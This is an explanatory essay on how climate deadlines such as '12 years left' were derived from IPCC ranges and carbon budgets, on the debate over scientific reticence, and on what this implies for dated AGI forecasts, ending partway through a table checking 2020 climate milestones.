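# Climate deadlines and scientific reticence as a precedent for dated AI warnings

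## How climate deadlines and AI dates are made

A dated warning is a public warning that names a year or a number of years. Climate campaigners have issued them for decades, and the best known, "12 years left", goes back to October 2018. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence do something similar when they name the year they expect machines to match human ability. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether such dates help. Some think a fixed year misleads the public and makes scientists lose credibility when it passes. Others think experts already say too little about how bad things could get, and that leaving out the year makes a warning easy to ignore.

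Most of these years come from calculations, which usually produce a wide range with conditions attached. The climate case is easier to follow because its figures are public.

### Where "12 years" came from

On 8 October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, released a special report on 1.5°C of warming, measured as the rise in global average surface temperature since the late 19th century. Governments had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. That day Jonathan Watts (2018) wrote in the Guardian, in *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*, that there were "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C.

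Other newspapers reported on the same document differently. According to Scientific American's *Don’t Fact-Check Scientific Judgment Calls*, the New York Times wrote of a strong risk of crisis "as early as 2040", while the New York Post wrote that there were 12 years "until we're doomed". In March 2019 Beto O'Rourke, then opening his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination, told a crowd in Iowa that scientists were "absolutely unanimous" that no more than 12 years remained for bold action.

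The number has at least two possible origins in the IPCC's work, one of which is a temperature forecast. In the summary for policymakers of *Special Report*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) estimated that human activity had already warmed the planet by about 1.0°C and was adding about 0.2°C per decade. If that rate continued, they wrote, warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which is 12 to 34 years after 2018. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the lower end of this range.

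A reader can roughly reproduce the range by hand. Half a degree at 0.2°C per decade takes 25 years, which from 2018 gives 2043. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), Myles Allen, the relevant lead author, put the best estimate at around 2040 because the rate was slightly above 0.2°C. He reached 2030 only by taking a worse value for both inputs, with 1.2°C of warming already in place and another 0.25°C coming each decade, so that the remaining 0.3°C takes 12 years. Both values lie within the IPCC's reported uncertainty, so 2030 was a real possibility in 2018, but it was the early edge of a range whose middle fell in the 2040s.

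Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* points out that the range refers to long-term warming, not to the first year in which the global average reaches 1.5°C, which can come earlier because of natural variability.

The other possible origin is a benchmark for emissions. The IPCC (2018) said in its press release of 8 October that global net emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) would need to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much CO2 from the air as they put in. The 45% comes from computer models of energy, land use and the economy. Researchers gathered the modelled pathways in which warming stays under 1.5°C, or exceeds it by less than 0.1°C, and looked at their emissions in 2030. The middle half of those pathways had cuts of 40% to 60%.

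Watts's article suggests this origin, since its only figure for 2030 is the 45% cut and it never mentions the range from 2030 to 2052. So Asayama and colleagues' account fits the arithmetic, but it may not describe what happened in the Guardian's newsroom. Diplomacy also influenced the choice of 2030 as a benchmark. Woodward, Borenstein and Yen (2019), in *AP fact check*, explained that the year was prominent because countries in the Paris Agreement had pledged to cut emissions by then.

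Neither figure dates a catastrophe. James Skea, a co-chair of the report, told the Associated Press that the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world", and that "there is no cliff edge". Kristie Ebi, another of its authors, said the same of both 2030 and 2052. The summary describes harm that grows with each fraction of a degree. Coral reefs, for instance, decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The summary comes closest to describing a cliff edge in a passage on the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which states with medium confidence that warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger instabilities that raise the sea by several metres. It gives no year for the trigger, and the rise would take hundreds to thousands of years.

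Some versions of the slogan hold up better than others. Natalie Mahowald, also an author, called 12 years a "robust number for trying to cut emissions". The column in Scientific American agrees, arguing that a collective expert judgment can be fairly paraphrased in a range of ways. That seems a reasonable defence of a politician who says the world has about a decade to make deep cuts, but a much weaker defence of "until we're doomed".

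### From a temperature limit to a countdown clock

The carbon budget also provides a way to set a date, in steps that Asayama and colleagues set out. In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous" with a number. From the mid-1990s policymakers increasingly took 2°C of warming as the threshold, and in Paris they added 1.5°C. Meanwhile, physicists found that peak temperature rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have emitted, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions. The carbon budget is the CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying under the temperature limit. Dividing it by a year's emissions gives the number of years until it runs out at that rate.

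The IPCC's carbon budget, counted from the start of 2018, was 420 billion tonnes of CO2 for a two-in-three chance of staying under 1.5°C of warming. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget would last 10 years, to the start of 2028.

The division assumes that the world emits at full rate until the budget runs out and then stops overnight. If emissions instead fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over T years, the total is the area of a triangle, ½ × 42 × T. Setting that equal to 420 gives T = 20, so the same budget lasts until 2038. A straight-line decline doubles the time for any budget. The IPCC's chapter on pathways gives similar figures, with net zero in about 20 years for this budget and about 30 for a budget of 580 billion tonnes.

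The 2018 summary contains four budgets for 1.5°C, because the size of the budget depends on the desired chance of staying within that limit and on how the planet's temperature is measured. One method uses air temperature everywhere. The other combines air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface, and it shows less past warming, which leaves a larger budget.

| Temperature measure | Chance of staying under 1.5°C | Budget from start of 2018 (billion tonnes) | Years at a constant 42 billion tonnes | Years if emissions fall in a straight line to zero |
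|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | 13.6 | 27.1 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | 18.3 | 36.7 |

The World Economic Forum's *The world will exceed its "carbon budget" in 12 years* (2018) is based on the 570 billion tonnes in the third row and has the budget running out in 2030 at constant emissions. The IPCC's round figures give the middle of 2031, so the article must have used slightly different inputs. In October 2018 there were three ways to arrive at 12 years, and each answered a different question.

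All four budgets are very uncertain. The IPCC put the uncertainty from the climate's response alone at 400 billion tonnes or more in either direction. Subtracting 400 billion from the smallest budget leaves 20 billion tonnes, about six months of emissions, while adding 400 billion gives the world nearly 20 years at the current rate. Uncertainty about past warming contributes another 250 billion tonnes either way, as does uncertainty about future emissions of other gases such as methane. Thawing permafrost could reduce the budgets by up to 100 billion tonnes this century.

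Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany have both run climate countdown clocks on their websites. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) records one reading from early February 2021 as 6 years, 333 days, 18 hours, 52 minutes and 25 seconds. That clock would reach zero in the first days of 2028, the same date given by dividing a carbon budget of 420 billion tonnes of CO2 by annual emissions of 42 billion tonnes and counting from the start of 2018. The clock showed the time left to the second, although the IPCC could not estimate it to within a decade.

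The clock also depends on what people do. Lower emissions slow it, net zero stops it, and removing CO2 from the air turns it back, as Asayama and colleagues note before arguing that the clock does more harm than good. The world has mostly let it run. In 2021 the IPCC estimated a remaining budget of 460 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5C, or 11.5 years of emissions from that January, according to Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C*. This is close to the 454 billion left after subtracting three years of emissions from the 2018 estimate of 580 billion. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts total emissions for 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes, and the German news agency dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) gives the project's remaining budget as 150 billion, which would last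 about three and a half years, again until around 2030.

### Event forecasts and action deadlines

"12 years" can be an event forecast or an action deadline. An event forecast is a claim that something will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a given date, such as "Warming is likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate". An action deadline is a claim that people must do something by a given date to keep a goal within reach. Piers Forster, who co-wrote the 2018 report, gave an example when he said that to prevent warming above 1.5°C "we must halve our emissions in 10 years", as quoted in the University of Leeds' *The most policy relevant, solution focussed report on climate change yet*.

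Anyone can check an event forecast by waiting, at least if its conditions are stated. An action deadline is harder to check because nothing visible has to happen on the day it passes. Missing it may make the goal unreachable, or only less likely or more expensive, and people who never shared the goal have no reason to notice.

Allen complained that slogan writers were vague about whether they meant that chaos would arrive after 12 years or that the world had 12 years in which to act, and he thought both readings misleading. The IPCC had not forecast chaos after 12 years, and the second reading misunderstood the deadline, because cuts have to begin at once for emissions to halve by 2030. Under the 420-billion-tonne budget, emissions can fall to zero over 20 years if cuts start immediately. If emissions stay level for five years first, half the budget is gone, and they then have to fall to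 zero in 10 years.

Allen also rejected the idea that a missed deadline ends the matter. He estimated that each further year of emissions adds about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air, at £150 to £500 a tonne plus disposal. At £200 a tonne, each year of delay would cost £8 trillion. After a deadline of this sort, the cost of meeting a particular goal starts to climb steeply, but it is still worth limiting.

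### AGI, AI timelines and the single year

AI forecasts usually give a date for a capability milestone, meaning a stated level of AI ability. The milestone that draws most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasters define it differently. One may require only that a system do most desk jobs as well as an ordinary employee, while another requires it to equal the best specialists in every field. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will be able to do in each coming year and still give AGI dates a decade apart, much as the choice of temperature measure changes the carbon budget.

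An AI timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. The best timelines spread probability over a range of years and leave some for "much later" and "never". Here is an invented example that a forecaster might have made in late 2026.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% |
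| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032 | 6% | 56% |
| 2033 | 5% | 61% |
| 2034 | 4% | 65% |
| 2035 | 4% | 69% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 85% |
| After 2045, or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2028, but the median, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is 2031. The median is later because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades from now. The forecast has no average year because it includes some chance that AGI never arrives.

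Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "AGI in 2028, says expert". The headline correctly reports the forecaster's most likely year, but the forecaster thinks there is an 86% chance that AGI arrives in some other year and an 80% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2028. If 2029 begins without AGI, readers will conclude that the expert was wrong, although the expert had considered this outcome four times as likely as AGI arriving by then. Titles have the same effect as headlines, and the best-known AI scenario of recent years, *AI 2027*, has a year in its title.

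"AGI by 2031" would be a better summary, but it leaves out most of the table. A second forecaster who is sure that AGI will come between 2030 and 2032 could have the same median, yet would see no need to prepare for AGI in 2028 and no chance of a long wait. The first forecaster gives real weight to both possibilities.

The median also moves later as years pass without AGI, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI. The forecaster drops the years through 2028 and rescales the remaining 80% of the probability to 100%, which moves the median from 2031 to 2033. The original table already implied this shift, though to an outsider it looks like a prophet postponing the end of the world.

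An event forecast can also yield an action deadline once someone decides how much risk to accept, which the forecast itself does not determine. A government that wants at least a four-in-five chance of having its rules in force before AGI would have to finish them by the end of 2028, three years before the median. A government that accepts an even chance could take until the end of 2031. Carbon budgets depend on the same kind of choice, with 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of meeting the temperature target and 580 billion for an even chance.

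## The case that scientists understate danger

Critics of "12 years left" complained that journalists and politicians had made the IPCC's findings sound more alarming than they were. Eleven years earlier, James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had made the opposite complaint, that scientists were keeping alarming conclusions to themselves. Other researchers have since tried to test his claim by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

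### Hansen on reticence

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalled a court case that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He had asserted that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who publicly agreed, demanding "Name one!", and he could not do so on the spot. Yet the relevant scientists had seemed to him deeply worried about the ice sheets in conversations and emails. He called their reluctance to say so publicly scientific reticence.

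Hansen thought scientists' reticence had several causes. Science rewards scepticism, and journals more readily accept papers that "do not push too far and are larded with caveats". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer suggested that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist came across as more authoritative, although nobody yet knew who was right. He also believed that researchers who played down the danger got grants more easily. Hansen (2017) recalled in a draft essay, *Scientific Reticence*, that he had lost funding this way himself when the US Department of Energy went back on a promise of $230,000 a year after his group published a 1981 paper on carbon dioxide and climate. That paper correctly forecast that the 1980s would probably be the warmest decade on record and that warming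 would stand out from natural variation in the 1990s.

Hansen explained scientists' reticence by timing. He wrote that concern about "crying wolf" is "more immediate" than concern about "fiddling while Rome burns". Researchers call the general pattern delay discounting, meaning that people give more weight to rewards and penalties that come soon. A scientist who predicts a disaster that fails to arrive can expect ridicule within a year or two, but one who understates a disaster 80 years away will not live to be criticized for it.

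James Hansen worried about ice sheets because they build up slowly from snow but can break up fast, since melting leads to more melting. Wet ice is darker than snow and absorbs more sunlight. Meltwater drains to the bottom of the sheet and lubricates it, so the ice slides faster towards the sea. Warmer seawater thins the floating shelves that hold back the ice behind them. The IPCC's 2007 report projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by the end of the century without counting any rapid change of this kind.

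Hansen used a calculation to show how far off that could be. If the ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles every decade, they add 2 cm in the next decade, 4 cm in the one after, and 256 cm in the decade ending in 2095. The total by then is about 5 metres, half of it from the last ten years. The total by 2045 is only 15 cm, so people who waited for a large rise before acting would wait far too long.

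Hansen said he could not prove that ten years was the right doubling time, but he trusted it more than a linear trend. So far, ice loss has not doubled that fast. An international comparison of satellite and other estimates found that the two ice sheets together added about 1 mm a year to sea level between 2016 and 2020. That is roughly the rate Hansen started from, and his example required 2 mm by then. One slow decade does not rule out faster loss later, but his figure of 5 metres should carry little weight as a forecast.

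Hansen did not ask scientists to name a year. He wrote that nobody can accurately predict sea level for a specific date because ice responds nonlinearly, and he committed himself only to a rise of metres "on the century timescale". He also accepted that caution suits the IPCC, since governments and thousands of scientists have to agree on its reports. He wanted a second, plainly written report from the US National Academy of Sciences.

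James Hansen's evidence for scientific reticence is mostly personal experience, and he admitted that he could not see how to prove it. His best outside support was a 1989 article in Science, published after he told Congress that human-made warming had begun. One participant at a scientific meeting told the reporter that in a secret ballot most people there would say greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that a scientist was "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

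### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues turned the complaint into a testable hypothesis that scientists lean towards the less alarming estimate, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". The four authors are two historians of science, a social scientist and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, who has worked on IPCC assessments. They collected studies that had compared IPCC projections with later measurements.

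The clearest result Brysse and colleagues reported was for sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Their other comparisons were more mixed.

| Subject and IPCC report | What later work showed | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 2001 | Rose 3.3 mm a year, against under 2 mm projected | Too low |
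| Temperature, 2001 | Rose 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range | Slightly low, within the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice, 2007 | Shrank in 2007 far below what any model had simulated | Too low |
| Strong hurricanes, 2007 | Ten experts with varied views reached a similar, slightly weaker judgement in 2010 | About right |
| Temperature and sea level, 1990 | Both rose less than projected | Too high |

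They also counted omissions as understatement. Frozen soils hold about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice the amount in the air, and IPCC projections left out the carbon those soils would release as they thawed.

Brysse and colleagues conceded that these studies cover a small share of all climate projections. The studies also overlap more than their paper suggests. Brysse and colleagues treat a 2009 review, the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, as an independent check on a 2007 paper by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues, but Rahmstorf was an author of both. The studies also cover short periods. Arctic sea ice set another record low in 2012, just before the Brysse paper came out, and that record still stood after the summer of 2025.

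Unlike Hansen, Brysse and colleagues thought scientists understate danger because of how much proof they demand. Fear of being wrong cannot by itself produce errors in one direction, because a forecast that is too low is as wrong as one that is too high. Scientists place the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the accepted view. They also prize restraint and calm, which makes them uneasy with any result that provokes strong emotion. So they ask for more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one.

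Statistical practice can also lead scientists to understate danger. The common requirement of 95% confidence reduces false alarms (Type 1 errors), where a researcher reports an effect that does not exist, but increases missed effects (Type 2 errors). That tradeoff is sensible when the question is academic, but it may be a bad one when the missed effect is a flood.

The authors thought political attacks on climate scientists had reinforced this caution but had not caused it. As evidence, they pointed to the 1980s, when many earth scientists resisted the idea that a meteorite had caused the dinosaurs' extinction, although no industry or party had a stake in the answer. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues preferred solutions that satisfied the "principle of minimum astonishment". The example makes it believable that scientists resist dramatic ideas without outside pressure,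 but it is weak evidence that they tone down their forecasts.

### NASA's warning of an Arctic ozone hole

Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011 about two cases. One began with a false alarm in 1992.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans, carry chlorine into the stratosphere. Most of that chlorine stays locked in compounds that don't destroy ozone. But when the air cools below about –78°C, thin clouds form, and reactions on their particles release the chlorine. When the sun returns after the polar winter, the chlorine forms chlorine monoxide, which destroys ozone in a cycle that produces more chlorine monoxide. This opens a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. The Arctic is usually milder, so it has fewer of these clouds.

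*Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (American Institute of Physics, 1992) reports that research aircraft found up to 1,500 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic in January 1992, compared with about 20 in ordinary summer air at middle latitudes. In one region the concentration was the highest yet measured at either pole. NASA held a press conference on 3 February. According to the activist newsletter RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, the agency said that a hole might cover most of Canada, northern New England and northern Europe, with ozone losses of up to 30% over Toronto and Boston. Time put the story on its cover, and within days the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for faster action against CFCs.

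No hole appeared, because the cold ended too soon. The period in which the clouds could form lasted 39 days that winter, compared with 68 in an average one. The American Institute of Physics dated the break in the weather to mid-January, and *Ozone-Destroying Chlorine Exist Longer This Year Than Last* (1993), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, put the warming in late January. Either way, the conditions behind the warning were already passing when NASA issued it. Ozone did fall by about 20% at heights of 16 to 17 km. The physicists' magazine added that the milder Arctic should prevent a loss severe enough to count as a hole, but the front pages left out that qualification.

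The press attacked NASA in May. The Washington Times hoped in an editorial that next time "fewer journalists, politicians and citizens heed the warning like sheep". The Wall Street Journal called the episode "another blow to the credibility of the space agency". Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) suggested that NASA had timed the announcement to support its budget request, and quoted Melvyn Shapiro, a meteorologist at another government agency: "This is about money." A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until "we have a complete story to tell".

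Conditions the following winter favored ozone loss even more. According to JPL, the stratosphere stayed cold through February, and chlorine monoxide remained abundant into early March, at levels similar to those seen over Antarctica before the 1992 hole. Still, no obvious hole formed over the Arctic until the winter of 2010 to 2011, nineteen years after the warning, when a long cold spell produced losses comparable to those in some Antarctic years. The scientists had been right that the Arctic could lose this much ozone, but wrong about which winter it would happen.

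Henry Lambright, who wrote a history of the ozone problem for NASA, concluded that policy debates may require scientists to speak before they have finished checking, because the chance to influence a decision passes. People remember an early warning as useful if the policy turns out well, but the agency that gave it "gets burned" if the warning turns out to be premature.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, described the result as a "crying wolf principle". He told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than the ones in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of those reports, agreed that the reports had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. He thought later authors were careful partly because the fossil fuel industry had attacked Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report.

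The authors asked in reply, "What is credibility being preserved for?" If scientists protect their reputations by keeping quiet about a real danger, the reputations do no good. The obvious answer to the question is that scientists need credibility for their next warning, as NASA would have in 2011. Researchers in other fields have measured whether one false alarm makes people ignore the next warning.

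The ozone case is indirect evidence for the hypothesis. It begins with scientists overstating a danger and shows how that hurt them. The claim that they then understated other dangers rests largely on the interviews, and Shanklin and Harris were speaking mainly as ozone specialists.

### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC's 2007 report projected sea level to 2100 without the most worrying component, rapid changes in the flow of West Antarctic ice. The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In the decade before the report, observers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than computer models had simulated, so the IPCC had to make its projection knowing that the models of flowing ice were unreliable.

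Brysse and colleagues list other ways the IPCC could have estimated sea-level rise in its 2007 report. It could have used ice-flow models despite their faults and explained those faults, gathered several rough estimates and discussed how far to trust each, or published a total and described it as a probable minimum. Instead, it added up the parts it could calculate well, which were the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, and included a small allowance that assumed ice flow would stay about the same. This gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 m. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 m.

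The IPCC disclosed the omission. A reader's comment at RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, quotes the panel's statement that its models left out the full effects of changes in ice flow. The panel also explained that its range was narrower than in its 2001 report mainly because it had better information about some of the uncertainties, and that the two ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had treated uncertainty the same way. Hansen pointed out that numerous media reports still described the predictions as "reduced", and argued that publishing such specific numbers made this response predictable.

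Richard Alley, a glaciologist and IPCC lead author, defended the decision. "We dug our heels in," he told Science, because they did not know enough to give an answer. New findings seemed at first to support him, as a Greenland glacier that had sped up slowed down again. Hansen compared citing the slowdown to citing a cold snap as evidence against global warming. Several authors told Brysse and colleagues that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. The four researchers accepted that it might have been, but found it equally plausible that the authors had been too cautious.

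Later assessments support the critics. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions, and it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m. The bottom of that likely range is above the top of the 2007 range, although the two use slightly different dates. Comparing two forecasts cannot prove that the earlier one was wrong, but later IPCC scientists, with better ice models, think the 2007 range covered too little of the possible rise.

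### Schmidt's objection

Gavin Schmidt, who later took over Hansen's job at the Goddard Institute, doubts that any of this shows a bias against drama. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he called the examples "weak tea". He thinks the sea-level decision shows that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate to qualitative reasoning, and that the ozone case shows that forecasters should say more clearly when a forecast depends on the weather. He added that the idea of reticence is convenient for anyone who wants to dismiss an expert's doubts about an exciting doomsday theory, and is hard to disprove because a reticent scientist will not admit to it.

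Schmidt also named scientists who had been willing to make dramatic predictions. Peter Wadhams and Wieslaw Maslowski predicted, by extending a curve into the future, that Arctic summer sea ice would almost disappear in the 2010s. Another group predicted imminent global cooling in 2008. Schmidt criticised the sea-ice forecasts for having no basis in physics, and noted that he and his colleagues had made a dramatic forecast about Arctic ozone in 2005 that proved correct.

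A commenter signing as Stefan, apparently Rahmstorf, replied that such people are exceptions. He wrote that scientists who take bold positions risk ridicule and public attack, and that a text many people must agree on tends towards what they can all accept. Another commenter, Urs Neu, thought that a preference for calculation could itself skew scientists' assessments, because they neglect developments that their models handle badly.

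Neu's point narrows the disagreement. If scientists leave out a process that would make things worse, their published estimate is too low, and a coastal planner who relies on it has the same problem whatever the scientists' motive. The explanations differ when the missing process would make things better. Scientists who avoid drama should be quick to include it, while scientists who merely prefer what they can calculate should leave it out as well, and their forecast will then be too high. Something like this happened in 1990, which supports Schmidt's reading. The IPCC's projections left out the cooling effect of sulphate pollution, which nobody could yet quantify well, and overstated the warming that followed. The panel also expected methane and CFCs to build up faster than they did.

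His account explains the IPCC's 2007 report less well. A wish to publish only calculable numbers explains why the panel left out rapid ice loss, but not why it presented the rest as a range with an upper limit when it could have called the same numbers a minimum.

Comparing what experts believe individually with what they sign jointly would test reticence more directly. Benjamin Horton, Rahmstorf and colleagues came close to this when they surveyed 90 sea-level specialists around the time of the IPCC's 2013 report. For high emissions, the specialists typically gave a likely rise of 0.7 to 1.2 m by 2100, while the IPCC gave 0.52 to 0.98 m. The gap is in the direction Hansen described, but it is modest, about 20 cm at either end, and nobody can yet say which group was closer to the truth.

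### How climate projections have fared since

Global temperature is the quantity that scientists have forecast most often and checked most thoroughly. Hansen's own 1988 projections ran too hot. He acknowledged that the real world, with emissions close to his model's middle scenario, reached 1°C of warming about five years later than the model had. The model's climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of CO2, was 4.2°C, and he thought the true figure was near 3°C.

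In 2020 Zeke Hausfather, Schmidt and two colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched closely, and fourteen did once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. If forecasters had a strong bias against drama, their projections should have been less accurate. Projections can also diverge from observations for years at a time. The IPCC reported in 2013 that 111 of 114 model runs had warmed faster than the planet between 1998 and 2012, though later warm years largely closed the gap.

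In the newest climate models, prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report, climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and the hottest models fitted past climates poorly. The IPCC judged that the likely range was 2.5°C to 4°C and gave the hottest models less weight. In Nature in 2022, Hausfather, Schmidt and others warned that simply averaging all the models would exaggerate future warming.

An even larger exaggeration came from the assumptions researchers fed into the models. The highest emissions scenario (RCP8.5, later SSP5-8.5) has CO2 emissions roughly doubling by 2050, and many studies of climate damage treated it as business as usual. Brysse and colleagues had counted emissions growth along this kind of path as another sign of underestimation, though they noted that such scenarios do not aim at short-term accuracy. Since 2018 emissions have grown only slightly, far too slowly to double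 by 2050.

In 2025 the scenario became the subject of a political dispute in the United States. A White House order on scientific standards criticised its use, and in a Department of Energy report, five critics of mainstream climate projections argued that models overestimate warming and that extreme scenarios distort policy. More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal of the report. The researchers who design scenarios for the next round of IPCC work have now replaced the scenario with a lower one. They describe emissions as high as the old one's as implausible, given cheap renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends.

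Some recent research on the pace of warming suggests that scientists have understated the danger. Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's indicators each year, estimated human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade for 2015 to 2024, up from 0.2°C in the IPCC's 2018 report. Grant Foster and Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and got about 0.35°C per decade since 2015. Hansen and his co-authors argued in 2025 that cleaner shipping fuel had thinned a haze that used to mask part of the warming. They put climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C and said the IPCC had underestimated both this sensitivity and the haze's cooling effect. The climate scientist Michael Mann disagreed, saying that warming remained within the range models had projected.

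The hypothesis that scientists understate danger has held in part. It fits sea level from 2001 onwards, since the sea rose faster than the IPCC projected in 2001 and the panel later raised its 2007 range. It also fits what several insiders said about writing by consensus. It fails as a general rule about climate science, because temperature projections have been roughly right and the common use of the highest scenario overstated the danger for years. The climate record also doesn't show which way experts in another field, such as AI, tend to err. The cause that Brysse and colleagues proposed remains unproven, since a preference for calculable results explains many of the same cases.

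Hansen's latest claim may provide a better test of whether scientists understate danger than anything available in 2013. The IPCC was right to discount the hottest models in 2021 if climate sensitivity is near 3°C. If it is near 4.5°C, the panel will have understated the danger as it did in 2007, this time in its temperature forecasts, which have so far been its most reliable.

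## The case against public climate deadlines, and its critics

Hansen wanted scientists to speak more plainly about rising seas, but he declined to name a year. Others who worry about the climate have named years, mostly because deadlines are easier to understand than physical quantities. Few people can picture a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and half a degree of average warming sounds like very little. Asayama and colleagues, who oppose climate deadlines, agree that a ticking clock conveys urgency to non-experts better than temperatures and carbon budgets do.

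Governments also need dates to plan with. Sou (2019), in *Don't kill climate deadlines*, a post on the climate blog HotWhopper, argued that a goal without a date is only partly defined. The world will reach net zero emissions eventually, if only because the fossil fuels run out. A date also shows when earlier decisions must be made. Countries usually write their climate plans for five or ten years at a time, so plans for a 45% cut by 2030 had to be put forward by the end of 2020, as the BBC's Matt McGrath had reported. Jerry DeMarco, Canada's environment commissioner, used similar reasoning to defend an interim objective for 2026. He told a parliamentary committee that "deadlines drive action", according to the record at openparliament.ca, and that thirty years had shown the danger of merely hoping to hit a distant target.

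Some scientists have calculated deadlines themselves. Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University and his colleagues estimated the "point of no return", the last year in which the world could start cutting emissions strongly and still stay under a temperature limit. For a 2°C limit, they arrived at 2035. In the European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action*, the team recommended the concept because it contains information about time.

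### The 2020 turning point

In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had run the UN's climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, published a comment in Nature with five co-authors, titled "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable unless global emissions began to fall by 2020. More than 60 scientists, executives and policy people signed the comment, which appeared just before a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

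The Potsdam Institute's *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020* (2017) chose that year because the United States could legally leave the Paris Agreement then and because, given the physics, later action would have almost no hope of meeting the 2°C limit. The institute's director, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, also hoped that a timetable would be partly self-fulfilling. He wanted emissions to halve every decade and compared this "carbon law" with Moore's law, the rule that computer chips double in power about every two years. He thought that if enough investors expected emissions to halve, they would invest in ways that made it happen.

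Rahmstorf and Levermann (2017) had set out the physics a few weeks earlier in *Why global emissions must peak by 2020*. They gave the remaining carbon budget for the Paris goals as 150 to 1,050 billion tonnes and took the midpoint, 600 billion, which would last 15 years at 39 billion tonnes a year. They wrote that emissions peaking in 2020 would have to reach zero within 20 years, or within 30 if the budget were 800 billion tonnes.

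If emissions stay level from the start of 2016 to the end of 2020, they use up 195 billion tonnes of the budget and leave 405 billion. A straight-line fall to zero can then take about 21 years. If the peak comes at the end of 2025, the fall has to take less than 11 years. At the top of their budget range, a 2020 peak would have left more than 40 years. The 2020 deadline therefore depended on physics, a sensible judgement about how fast an economy can change, and a choice of budget from a sevenfold range.

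The *Nature* article added milestones for 2020 in six areas, which made its warning unusually easy to check. Jesse Reynolds, an environmental law scholar in California, checked it three years later in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020).

| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| No approvals of coal plants after 2020, and existing ones retiring | 68 gigawatts of new coal capacity in 2019 |
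| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% a year for renovations of any standard |
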